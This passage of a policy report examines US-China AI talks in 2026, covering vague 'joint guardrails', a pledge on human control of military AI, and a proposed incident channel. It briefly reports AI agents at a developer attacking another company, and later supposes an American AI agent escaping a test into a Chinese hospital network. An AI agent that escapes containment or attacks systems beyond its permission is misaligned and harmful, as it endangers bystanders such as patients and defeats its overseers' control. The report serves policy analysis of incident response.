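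American accounts went further but gave few details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without explaining what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

On the same day, Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death") asked what would count as human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm every strike. The article also cited a narrower precedent from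 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The military promise would be hard to check because of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. To confirm that a human approves each strike, an inspector would have to see how the other side's command system works, and no military would allow that. The promise may still have some value, because officers on both sides could cite it when arguing against handing such decisions to a machine. But a government should not relax its defences because of it.

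### What the rivals still withhold

Neither government has announced any exchange of training methods, model weights or offensive tools, and there is no sign that either considered one. They also have not agreed to tell each other how strong their secret models are. The planned exchanges therefore do little to change each side's worst-case estimates of the other's hidden programmes, which depend on that information.

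Meanwhile the rivalry has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

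In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A Chinese official could make the same argument to justify trying to overtake the United States. Even if both were sincere, each country's pursuit of a lead would make the other less secure.

American analysts disagree about how much more the two sides could do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks it matters more that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the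 relationship allows. The race models partly support both views, since a leader that feels safely ahead is freer to cooperate, and rivals that think they are level have more reason to hurry.

McGuire does see the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Such measures can work without much trust. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to warn each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The warning gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. This greatly reduces the chance that someone will mistake a test for an attack, without revealing how to build the missile.

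An AI incident report could be similarly limited. Suppose an American agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network. The United States could report when the escape happened, which internet addresses the agent was using, what it had been told to do and whether anyone had stopped it. The hospital could use this to find and remove the agent. The United States would not have to describe how the developer had trained the model. Whether to disclose the software flaw that let the agent in would be a harder choice, because the hospital would need to repair it but American intelligence might want it left unrepaired.

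Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, points out that before the channel can carry such a report, each government has to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a government that relied on a company for information might have nothing to report when the other side called. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, wants to know whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI and a market crash would each need different people to handle it.

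Triolo also thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if it protects sensitive information well enough. A government that expects its reports to help the other side's hackers will send vague ones or none. It would be safest to start with incidents in civilian systems, where the victim often already knows most of the facts.

In early December, the presidents had yet to hold their next meeting, expected that month at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("A 'coalition of the willing' for AI"), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes over the G20 presidency there and wants an international AI safety pact at the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. He would need support from both Washington and Beijing, and he seemed likely to begin with private talks rather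 than a proposal in Miami.
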